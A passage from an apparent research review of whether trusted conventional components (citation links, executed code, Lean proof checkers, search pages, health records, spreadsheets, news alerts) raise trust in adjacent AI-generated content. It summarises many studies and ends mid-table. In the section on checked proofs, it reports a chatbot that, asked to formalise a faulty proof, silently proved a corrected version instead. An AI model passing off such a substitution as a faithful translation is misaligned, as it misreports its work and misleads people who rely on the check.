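Citations make people rate generated answers as more trustworthy, and in the largest experiment, invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones. But citations can have the opposite effect on behaviour. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were given real, relevant sources. Both results bear on pull-up, because a conventional component (the link) may raise trust in the generated sentence next to it. There is less evidence on how readers respond to executed code and checked proofs, though it is fairly clear what those steps leave unchecked.

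### What a passed check is worth

| Conventional step | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A link that opens | A page exists at that address | Whether the page supports the sentence, and whether the page is right |
| Code that runs | The result follows from the program and its data | Whether the formula and data suit the question, and whether the text reports the result correctly |
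| A proof checker that accepts a proof | The formal statement follows from the stated axioms | Whether the prose makes the same claim |

Bayes' rule gives a way to tell a warranted gain in trust from an unwarranted one. When a check passes,

odds that the claim is true = earlier odds × P(pass if true) / P(pass if false).

Suppose, using invented percentages, that a reader gives a generated sentence an 80% chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1. If its link would open 98% of the time whether or not the sentence is true, a working link is no evidence either way, and her belief should stay at 80%. Now suppose she reads the cited page and finds that it supports the sentence. If cited pages support 90% of true sentences but only 15% of false ones, such support is six times as likely for a true sentence, so the odds become 24 to 1 and her belief should rise to 96%. If merely seeing the link makes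 her trust the sentence more, she is extending her trust in the web page to the sentence without good reason, unless she knows that the product cites only pages that support its sentences.

### Citations and stated trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Some of those shown citations saw random links taken from earlier participants' questions. The rest saw valid citations, which the software found by running a web search on the chatbot's finished answer, so even these were related pages rather than the answer's real sources.

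Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gains were less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the difference between one and five citations was not significant.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increased trust, but their figures support this only weakly. After they adjusted for participants' backgrounds, valid citations added 0.39 points and random ones added about 0.13, which could be due to chance. They compared random citations directly with no citations only for answers where participants had checked the link, and found no significant difference (7.55 against 7.73). They also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, so their margins of error are probably too narrow.

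Participants saw only a number in brackets and couldn't tell whether a link was valid or random unless they moved the mouse over it, which they did for about one answer in ten. Checking therefore can't explain most of the gap between valid and random links, and much of it may be a chance difference between the groups.

A much larger experiment gives a clearer answer. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI search feature on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links raised both trust ratings and people's stated willingness to share the answer with a friend. Broken, invalid or made-up links produced the same gain as valid ones. The links had a larger effect on people with less education. By the rule above, the gain from the bad links was unwarranted. However, people who say they would share an answer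 may not do so, and most of the nine topics have no simple right answer against which to judge whether participants accepted a wrong one.

People also tended to prefer answers with more citations in *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study in which users put their own questions to two anonymous AI models with web search and cast more than 12,000 votes for the better answer. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the sentence it was attached to. Supporting and irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost equally strongly (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27), while citations that contradicted the sentence had no significant association. These results are correlational, and answer length may account for part of them, because longer answers also won more often and have more room for citations of either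 kind.

Credibility ratings can also fail to reflect an effect on what people believe. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four ways of displaying citations with a version that had none. The displays made little difference to how credible people found the answers, but a sidebar that kept the sources in view increased their agreement with claims about the topic they were researching.

### Few people open the link

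A citation can justify trust if readers check it, but most don't. Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. That figure is generous because it counts moving the mouse over a citation to see the web address as a check. By this measure, about 42% of the participants who had citations checked at least one answer.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports similar behaviour on several commercial chatbots. ChatGPT users checked most often, hovering over about 22% of references and clicking on about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

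Ding and colleagues found that people who checked citations gave lower trust ratings. They think this is because sceptical people check more, which is plausible, but finding a poor source could also lower a rating. Surprisingly, participants who looked at a random link did not trust the chatbot any less on later questions. They may have seen an unfamiliar address and moved on without realizing it was unrelated to their question.

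### Sources and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured whether people accept wrong answers. They asked 308 Americans eight hard two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered the same questions and got half of them wrong. The researchers varied whether its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. All the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate.

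| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Confidence after a wrong answer (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more than bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

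Sources cut over-reliance by ten percentage points without an explanation and by about six with one. They also seemed to increase agreement with right answers, though this could be due to chance. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. An explanation is also generated text, and it can be as fluent for a wrong answer as for a right one.

People accepted wrong answers less often when the answers came with sources, but they rated those answers as better justified (3.90 against 2.81 on a seven-point scale) and were more confident in their own final answers. A product team that looked only at these ratings would conclude that sources make people more credulous.

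The improvement was smaller than it could have been, because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked rejected its answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the comparison doesn't prove that clicking caused the difference. Even after opening at least one relevant source, people still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time.

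Kim and colleagues note that the best display depends on how accurate the AI is. If the agreement rates in the table held at every level of accuracy, people would get more questions right with sources alone than with sources and an explanation only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would get 69% right with sources alone, 74% with both, and 90% by accepting every answer. The agreement rates would surely change as people got used to a better AI, so these figures illustrate the trade-off and are not a forecast.

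These results fit with Li and Aral's. Links raise stated trust whatever their quality, and good links also give people a way to catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant sources could make over-reliance worse, but they did not test this. A study could do so by attaching irrelevant links to wrong answers and counting how many people accept the answers, which neither Li and Aral nor Ding and colleagues did. A wider range of questions would also help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) points out that most studies use general knowledge or fact-checking instead of the personal questions people bring to chatbots.

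### Correct arithmetic, wrong formula

Many chatbots can write and run a short program, which removes the risk of an arithmetic slip but doesn't correct a wrong formula or incomplete data. Suppose sales grew from 400 to 500 and a manager asks for the growth rate. If the model writes a program that divides the increase by the new figure instead of the old one, the program returns 20%, but the right answer is 25%. The result could also be wrong if the sales table leaves out refunds.

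Running without errors is therefore weak evidence that an analysis is right. Suppose a user is 90% confident in a generated query, and correct queries always run. If 86% of wrong queries also run, as with the simplest system in *Reward Blindness*, seeing the query run should raise her confidence to only 91.3%. With the most accurate system, 99% of wrong queries run, so her confidence should rise to only 90.1%.

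Calculation is much better evidence when it tests the claim itself. In one of the wrong explanations that Kim and colleagues used, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations listed are 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share 49.5%. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. Participants agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, against 83.3% when the explanation was consistent, so some people noticed the contradictions, but most still accepted the answers. Software that did this division and displayed the result might help, and any change in trust would be warranted because the calculation tests the claim.

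### Agents that plan and then act

Tools can also carry out actions. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI agent, a language model that completes tasks by calling other software. The six simulated tasks included booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out with its tools. The researchers varied how much users took part in each stage and studied users' stated trust separately from task outcomes.

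Users who took part could repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution. This improved the results but did not make their trust match the agent's actual success. He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong. Taking part was also mentally demanding, made users less confident in their decisions, and made the plans worse in some tasks.

A booking tool will reserve a seat for the wrong day as dependably as for the right one, so a successful booking confirms only that the request went through. The plan is the natural place to catch the mistake, but it is generated text and can look sensible even with a wrong date. The study supports concern about plausible plans more than concern about trustworthy tools. The researchers varied users' involvement but not the tools' reliability, so the results can't show whether dependable tools increased trust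 in the plans.

### Checked proofs and the prose around them

Proof checkers offer the strongest guarantee of the three. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, and about 45% of them came with code for Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step of a formal proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, explains how to interpret such code. A reader should first check whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper.

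The post gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal version is false. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement. It would reject any attempted proof, but a different mistake could produce a statement that is true and much weaker than the intended one.

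For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees "Lean code included" beside a paper's title could easily assume that it covers the main theorem.

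Even so, the code justifies a large gain in trust on average. Suppose a mathematician would give a typical paper in the collection an 80% chance of having a correct main theorem. If the code fully settles the main theorem in 252 of 290 cases and is irrelevant to it in the other 38, she should raise her estimate to about 97% when she knows only that a paper has code. If she also reads the formal statement, she can be nearly certain about the 252 papers and should stay at 80% for the rest. The calculation assumes that the code compiles and that the 252 statements are faithful, and Xena notes that nobody has yet checked this systematically.

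Checking a formal statement can be hard. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is indirect. The system proved the theorem, which would probably have been impossible if a definition were wrong.

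A correct formal proof also does not show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked a chatbot to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem says that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the translation had passed would trust the faulty proof more.

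Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. For example, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of its input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. The Lean code still establishes the main result, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong. But Lean has not checked the paper's stronger bound, which matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, a problem they rank as harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop). This result concerns the worst case, so a specialist may still be able to compare a particular paper with its code.

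The checker itself can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Lean accepted a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. An older version of an independent checker accepted it too, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of the bug report. By October, Lean came with four additional checkers, one of which has a formal proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

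Running more proof checkers strengthens the formal guarantee, but the guarantee still doesn't cover the prose. The anonymous website behind *The Footprint Moved* ran six checkers on the 26 Lean files that support its pages. All six accepted every file, yet the site's owners found 13 statements on the pages that claimed more than the files prove. They found them by comparing the pages with the code, which no proof checker does. None of this work on Lean measured readers' trust or behaviour, so it shows where readers could be misled but not how often they are.

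## Do people trust generated content more inside software they already rely on?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would put the same generated answers inside two versions of a conventional product, one more reliable or familiar than the other, and count how often people accepted wrong answers in each. The available evidence comes mostly from products in daily use, where generated text sits beside search results, medical records, spreadsheet formulas or news headlines. People in these settings use generated content, and some probably miss its errors, but the evidence doesn't show that the surrounding product causes either.

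Accepting an error inside a trusted product is weak evidence that the product raised someone's trust in the generated content, because people accept errors elsewhere too. Suppose 60 of 100 doctors approve a wrong draft reply in a records system they have used for years, and 57 of another 100 approve the same draft in a plain text window. The records system would then account for about three of the 60 approvals. The other doctors may have been in a hurry, liked how the draft read, found earlier drafts useful or trusted the company that supplied it.

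### The nearest experiments

Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, varied the host but not its reliability. Each of the 606 participants read four short factual texts, two from Wikipedia and two by ChatGPT. One group saw all four on what looked like a Wikipedia page, another in ChatGPT's window, and a third as plain text. Wikipedia was probably the more familiar host, since half of the participants used online encyclopedias at least several times a week and only 27% used language models that often.

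The host software made no detectable difference. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three groups (p = 0.85), and competence ratings were almost as close. With about 200 people in each group, the margin of error for comparing two groups is roughly 0.12 points, so a large effect on these ratings is unlikely.

This is limited evidence against pull-up in stated trust. The ratings were so high that a familiar page had little room to raise them. The study also can't measure over-reliance, because the researchers checked the generated texts and found no major mistakes that readers could have wrongly accepted. People who read ChatGPT's text on a Wikipedia page may also have assumed that Wikipedia's editors wrote it.

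In a large search experiment, Li and Aral kept the text the same but varied what they told participants about its origin. Participants trusted the text less, and were less willing to share it, when they believed AI had produced it than when they took it for an ordinary search result. The difference in trust is not very robust, because its statistical significance changed in one robustness check and, among the nine topics, it was significant only for inflation.

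Participants who took the text for an ordinary search result also clicked less and spent less time on it. People may therefore examine generated text less closely when they don't realize it is generated. But the experiment compared two descriptions of a text, and did not test whether a reliable search engine makes people less careful with a summary they know is AI-generated.

### Summaries above search results

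Since 2024, Google has shown a generated summary, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary links on many results pages. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) examines a month of browsing by 900 people in the United States. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of their visits to pages with a summary.

The 1% figure is well below the rates at which chatbot users open references, but it does not show that people believed the summaries. Some may have ignored them, and others may have checked them against the ordinary links underneath, which the figure does not count.

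*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 participants that tested whether these summaries change what people think. The researchers made mock results pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had no summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with asterisks marking statistically significant ones.

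| What participants reported | Benefits summary vs none | Harms summary vs none | Benefits summary, top vs middle | Harms summary, top vs middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25* | −0.27* | +0.10 | −0.17* |
| Intended behaviour | +0.09 | −0.21* | +0.08 | −0.11 |
| Support for policies | +0.04 | −0.23* | −0.02 | −0.07 |

The summaries moved people's attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation towards the position in the summary. The measures were stated attitudes and intentions. The issues were open to debate, so a person who moved towards that position had not necessarily accepted an error.

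Trust in the search engine could have contributed, but so could other factors. No group read the same text outside a results page, so any clear and persuasive paragraph might have had the same effect. Position explains part of the effect, at least for the summaries about harms. Usefulness may explain more of it, because the summaries about benefits had a stronger effect on the attitudes of people who knew less about the issue and so had more to learn. Those summaries also had more effect on people who trusted AI in general, which suggests that some participants were responding to the AI rather than to the search page. Xu and colleagues did not vary time pressure or the name of the search engine.

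Easy access to conventional search does not stop people from accepting wrong answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. For example, it named French Guiana instead of Suriname as the country with the most forest per person. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

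Some people checked every answer and others never checked. Their existing opinions, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, predicted checking better than the answer's properties did. People who consulted a second AI source tended to give more correct answers, while those who used ordinary web search did not.

When the chatbot was wrong, participants also agreed with it more if its style was warm rather than neutral. The payment may have encouraged haste, since participants earned £0.10 for each question they answered and could move on after ten seconds. The experiment measured real over-reliance, but every participant had access to web search, so it can't show whether that access made them trust the chatbot more.

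### Draft replies in patient records

Many hospitals let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some now use a language model to draft the replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. Most of the live trials took place in the inbox of Epic, a health-record system, and many used GPT-4. The draft appears in the same inbox where the doctor reads the patient's message, and the doctor can edit it or start from a blank reply.

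In the live trials, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending, which suggests that they did not readily trust whatever appeared in a familiar records system. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports higher use at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, where clinicians chose the draft as a template in 58% of cases. When they kept more than a tenth of a draft, about 86% of its text went into the final message on average. Writing took less time with those drafts, but clinicians took longer to read before they acted, so the total time in the inbox stayed about the same.

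These figures don't separate good drafts from bad ones, so they can't show over-reliance. Editing a draft doesn't prove that someone checked it carefully either, because they can reword the greeting and miss a wrong dose.

AI-drafted replies to patients do contain errors. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary-care conversations found that the drafts often missed clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a test on portal messages written by patients aged 12 to 17 or by adults on their behalf. GPT-4 recognized the adult writers only 76% of the time, but it disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases.

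Fluent writing could explain some acceptance of bad drafts. In another experiment in that review, 49 health professionals judged 20 replies, half written by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. They rated the generated replies higher for empathy and readability, but their ratings for accuracy and relevance did not differ significantly. They correctly identified 73% of the generated replies but only half of the doctors' replies. Because this was a simulation, the higher ratings probably came more from the writing than from any records system.

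Usefulness is also a plausible explanation, though the time savings are small. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that researchers at New York University found that drafts cut response times by about 7%, or 20 seconds. The scoping review found inconsistent time savings overall, but many clinicians felt that the drafts lightened their work. Doctors in outpatient care spend nearly half of their working day on records and desk work, according to research cited in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, so a tired doctor might accept a wrong draft in any software.

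A hospital's approval is a separate reason for trust. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* points out that doctors can use a general chatbot in a web browser without any purchase, technical integration or formal decision by their employer. But a draft appears inside the records system because the hospital chose to deploy the tool, which a doctor may reasonably take as a sign that somebody tested it. If doctors checked these drafts less than text from a browser, the difference might reflect trust in the hospital's judgement rather than in how well the system stores allergies and test results.

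### A language model in a spreadsheet cell

In Excel, the generated part can look almost exactly like the conventional part. To add up ten cells, a user types =SUM(B1:B10). To have a language model sort ten comments into categories, she types =COPILOT followed by an instruction and the same range of cells. Both formulas put their results in the grid, where other formulas can use them. To check whether a result came from a model, she has to select its cell and read the function name in the formula bar.

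Microsoft's guide *COPILOT Function* recommends the function for summarizing, classifying and writing text. It advises against using it for numerical calculations and tells people to use ordinary formulas for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility". The guide also rules out financial reports, legal documents and lookups within a workbook, and warns that results may change over time even when the formula does not. An earlier version of the guide called the function non-deterministic.

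This advice is sound, but it is easy to violate in a spreadsheet. If a user has the function label 100 customer comments as positive or negative, and each label has a 95% chance of being right, an ordinary formula can then count the positive labels perfectly, but on average five of the 100 labels will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only 0.6%. A colleague who checks the counting formula will find nothing wrong with it.

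Microsoft suggests that people who don't want their results to recalculate should paste them back as plain values. This also removes the formula that identified the results as generated, so a generated label then looks the same as one that somebody typed.

Reviewers soon found mistakes. Office Watch's *Excel’s Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands* describes a test in which the function was asked to "sum the numbers above" and returned 15, which was wrong and which the reviewer could not explain. Adding the word "all" produced a very different number. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, called the function a little "buggy" after it changed the region in a prompt and got odd results. The Office Watch reviewer called using the function for sums "deeply stupid", which is a fair reading of Microsoft's guide. But someone who has done sums in Excel for 20 years and never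 read the guide might well try it.

These reviewers' trials don't measure whether ordinary users believe the numbers. A spreadsheet would be a good place for the missing experiment because a total such as 15 contains no prose, so fluent writing could hardly explain why users accepted a wrong one. They might still accept it because the tool is useful or because of Microsoft's reputation. They might also mistakenly believe that Excel does the addition and the model only interprets their request.

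In some spreadsheet tools, the model writes an ordinary formula and Excel calculates it. *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2024) proposes measures of trust for such formulas. Users can read the formula before they accept the result, whereas with the COPILOT function they can read their own request but not the steps that led to the answer.

### False headlines beside the BBC's logo

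Apple's phones can summarize several notifications in a line or two. In December 2024, this feature turned a BBC headline into a false report that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines* reported that the BBC said it had contacted Apple "to raise this concern and fix the ...". Apple declined to comment at the time.

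Other false alerts said that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before he played it and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*. The feature also shortened a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". Willison (2024), a blogger who recorded that example, believed that a small language model on the phone wrote the summaries.

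The false headlines appeared beside the BBC's logo. The only sign of AI was a small icon showing an arrow and two lines of text, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*. Apple first promised the BBC a software update that would label AI-written summaries more clearly, then suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps.

Nobody measured how many readers believed the alerts, so this case may be a weaker example of pull-up than the logo makes it seem. The errors became known because some people noticed them, and anyone who believed an alert would have had no reason to complain. A few famous mistakes are also weak evidence of the feature's reliability, which depends on how many summaries it got right.

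Readers could have believed the alerts for several reasons. People often glance at notifications while doing something else, which leaves little time for doubt. A headline is too short for good writing to make much difference, but it can still sound like news. Most summaries may also have been accurate and useful. Trust in a brand is the best explanation, and two brands were involved, the BBC and Apple.

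Many readers may not have known that the summary was generated. Someone who thinks the BBC wrote it is trusting the BBC and has no opinion about Apple's summarizer. This still counts as pull-up in reliance if she accepts the summary because of the BBC's record, but it differs from trust transfer, in which a person knows that the two parties are separate. The remedy may also differ, because a clear statement of who wrote the summary could correct a mistake about authorship but might do little for a reader who already knows that Apple's AI wrote it and trusts it anyway.

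False alerts could also cause pull-down, meaning they lower trust in the source they appear to come from. A reader who learns that Mangione did not shoot himself, and still thinks the BBC wrote the alert, has reason to trust the BBC less.

### When people distrust the host

A familiar product can also make people wary of what its owner adds to it. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 27 young adults in Sweden and Norway to use My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, for four weeks. Some found it natural to try the chatbot because it was in an app they already used. Others worried about advertising and the use of their data because of Snapchat's reputation as a commercial platform.

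Most participants found My AI capable of everyday tasks, and one cooked a good carbonara from its instructions. Many still would not rely on it for facts they needed to verify, because it gave no sources. The study used open-ended questions about trust, recruited people through the researchers' own networks and did not compare My AI with the same chatbot outside Snapchat. It still shows that familiarity with an app and trust in its owner can have opposite effects on trust in the chatbot, so an experiment on host products should measure them separately.

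A consumer survey weakly supports the same conclusion. PYMNTS's *Embedded AI Is Losing the Trust Race to Dedicated Platforms* reports that people find dedicated AI tools more helpful than AI built into apps and websites. But helpfulness is not the same as trust, and dedicated tools may be better or do more.

### Engineers who see ordinary software

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields such as telecommunications, defence, banking and government. Three of the practitioners treated generative AI mainly as a continuation of earlier software.

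One practitioner leads development at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines. Airlines have used optimization programs for decades without being able to see how the programs reach their answers, and some 10,000 crew members may wonder why a plan did not give them what they wanted. The company judges such software by its results, and this practitioner would judge AI the same way. An engineering lead at a retail bank gave a different reason. The model only makes suggestions, a person approves them, and the bank requires human involvement in every AI system. The third, who works in government IT, thought the main worries about AI, such as security, maintenance and staff using unapproved tools, existed before it, although AI makes them grow faster.

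The crew planner compared AI to software that people already had to measure because they could not see inside it, and did not argue that AI must be reliable because older programs were. The same person complained that when eight outputs in ten are correct, nobody can tell which two are wrong. For a practitioner who thinks this way, seeing AI as ordinary software is a reason to keep checking it. The practitioners' reasons therefore suggest something other than pull-up, in which a good opinion of old software passes to the new kind.

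The approach depends on quick feedback. Bosch and colleagues note that results appear within seconds when an airline is recovering from a disruption, but only after weeks in monthly planning. A wrong but plausible figure from a data assistant may never produce any feedback. Human approval has a similar weakness if the person cannot tell a good suggestion from a bad one. The banker reported that colleagues were copying generated content into their work with no record of its source.

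Others in the study saw a sharper break between conventional software and AI. One practitioner who modernizes business software said, "I don't trust AI at all," and relied on external checks. A national digital service never gave the model citizens' raw personal data. The researchers chose participants for their experience and variety, so the numbers on each side can't be used to estimate how common each view is. The interviews recorded what practitioners said about trust, not how often they or their users accepted wrong outputs.

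An architect of defence surveillance systems described a hybrid system much like the data assistant, in which a deterministic layer handles the data and a language model interprets it. The architect could accept variation in the model's wording as long as the facts were correct. Reliable data does not guarantee correct facts in the output, because the model can misreport a correct table, and checking the database again would not reveal the error.

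## Can interface design make people judge each component separately?

Some interface designs have led people to rate components more separately, but none has clearly changed how people use the components. Researchers have tried telling participants how accurate each component is, making the components look different, and giving them separate voices. They built nearly all of these designs to keep an unreliable component from lowering trust in reliable ones (pull-down). Little is known about whether the same designs would keep a dependable database from making people overtrust the AI that writes its queries (pull-up).

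### Telling people how accurate each aid is

The simplest remedy is to tell people which aid is imperfect. Rice and Geels tried this in their 2010 experiment with four gauges. According to Winter and colleagues, even accurate and detailed information about each aid's reliability did not stop the imperfect aid from affecting how participants treated the others. Participants had no second task, so they were probably not too busy to use the information.

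Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. They measured behaviour by recording how often participants agreed with each aid. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but participants' agreement still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

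Performance can improve even if people treat all the aids alike. Suppose three aids are always right and the fourth is right 70% of the time. A participant uses their advice to decide whether each gauge shows a failure. She cannot tell good advice from bad and agrees with every aid 80% of the time, so she gets 75.5% of her answers right. If the information leads her to agree with every aid 90% of the time, she gets 84% right, because most of the advice is good. But she also accepts 27 of the 30 mistakes the faulty aid makes in every 100 pieces of advice, up from 24.

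Telling customers how dependable most of a hybrid product's software is might improve their average results but also make them more likely to accept a bad query. A test of such a message should therefore measure how often customers accept wrong outputs, separately from their average results.

### Drones with known accuracy

Shaw's four-drone experiment tested the same remedy in a more realistic task, where students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before accepting a drone's identification. Shaw told the informed students each drone's accuracy rate before they began and gave them feedback after every response. Earlier research by Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce had found that feedback reduced poor decisions about when to use automation.

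Uninformed students with one faulty drone trusted all four about equally, but informed students gave ratings closer to each drone's actual reliability. The information changed performance much less. Informed students identified slightly more targets correctly than uninformed students who also had a faulty drone, but the pattern across the four drones was similar. Shaw concludes that the information made trust more specific to each component but did not improve performance.

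Some pull-down also remained. In the study by Walliser and colleagues, participants gave perfect drones lower ratings and checked more identifications even though they had received performance information. They also spent longer looking at photographs and made more mistakes.

The lower ratings are the clearest sign of pull-down here. Checking a drone more often is sensible when you know it is wrong 30% of the time, so extra checking counts as pull-down only where it involved the perfect drones. A faulty drone can also reduce a person's overall accuracy without changing how they treat the others.

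This result casts doubt on the idea that people pool their experience of components only because they have seen too little of each. A student who knows that a drone is always right doesn't need to judge it by its neighbours. But she may doubt the reliability figure or forget which drone it describes. Her trust rating may also reflect a general unease that has little to do with how accurate she expects the drone to be. In *Exploring system wide trust prevalence and mitigation strategies with multiple autonomous agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2023) returned to how common system-wide trust is and how to reduce it.

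For pull-up, the most encouraging finding is that information stopped people from rating a weak component almost as highly as its strong neighbours. But a gap between ratings can widen because the weak component's rating falls or because the strong components' ratings rise, and only a fall would reduce misplaced trust in the weak component.

Informed students received accuracy rates and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them separated the ratings. This matters for software because a company could easily supply accuracy rates but not feedback. It can test its query writer on questions with known answers and publish the score. To give feedback after every real question, it would need to know the right answer, and then it could show the user that answer instead.

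### Making components look different

Gestalt psychology studies how people see separate things as a group, for example because they are close together or look alike. *The effect of Gestalt psychology on the system-wide trust strategy in automation* (Bean, Rice and Keller, 2011) applied it to automated aids in a flight simulation. According to Lopez and colleagues, participants adopted system-wide trust and performed worse with all the subsystems, regardless of how reliable each one was.

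In 2018, Kluck and colleagues changed the appearance of the components more directly. Participants worked with four drones to identify targets. For half of the participants the drones looked similar, and for the rest they differed in colour, wing shape and size. Lopez and colleagues report that both groups treated the drones as a single system, both in how much they said they trusted them and in whether they followed their advice.

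Lopez and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the differences but still thought of each drone as just another drone. This seems plausible, because the drones all did the same job and their wing shapes didn't indicate which one made mistakes. However, Lopez and colleagues count even a slight influence as system-wide trust, so a design that cut pull-down from 20 points to two would still have failed by their criterion. The result therefore does not prove that appearance has no effect on the size of the pull-down.

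Lyons and colleagues tried something similar with their fighter pilots. They gave the drones different kinds of names and suggested that their capabilities differed. Dolan reports that these differences had no significant effect on the pilots' trust. But the pilots had shown no detectable pull-down, so the design had little to prevent. Lyons also told Dolan that the missions may not have given pilots enough reason to use the differences.

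People may not judge components separately even when the components have very different functions. In surveys by Rice and colleagues, a false low-fuel warning lowered people's stated trust in other parts of an imagined car, even those as different from a fuel light as antilock brakes. Similarly, participants in Ross's experiment rated a strong and a weak robot no more separately when the robots had different designs than when they were identical.

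A data assistant's table already looks quite different from its generated summary, so giving each its own panel or colour scheme would probably add little. A visual difference might help more if it showed users something specific, such as a mark that always means a model wrote the text.

### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues went further and made the components seem like separate individuals. Earlier work by Nass, Steuer and Tauber had shown that people can distinguish several voices from one device. In Lopez and colleagues' smart-home experiment, 41 students heard a single named assistant for the whole house, and another 41 heard four assistants, each with its own name, synthetic voice and room.

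Each trial set a target brightness for the lights in every room. Students could adjust a light with a slider in a simulated phone app or leave it to an assistant. At the end of the trial, the assistant reported whether it had succeeded in each room it handled. The table shows the results before and after the living-room automation fell from 100% to 60% reliability. Trust is on a scale from 0 to 100, and use is the share of trials in which students chose the automation. The figures for the other three rooms are averages.

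| Measure | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living-room automation | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
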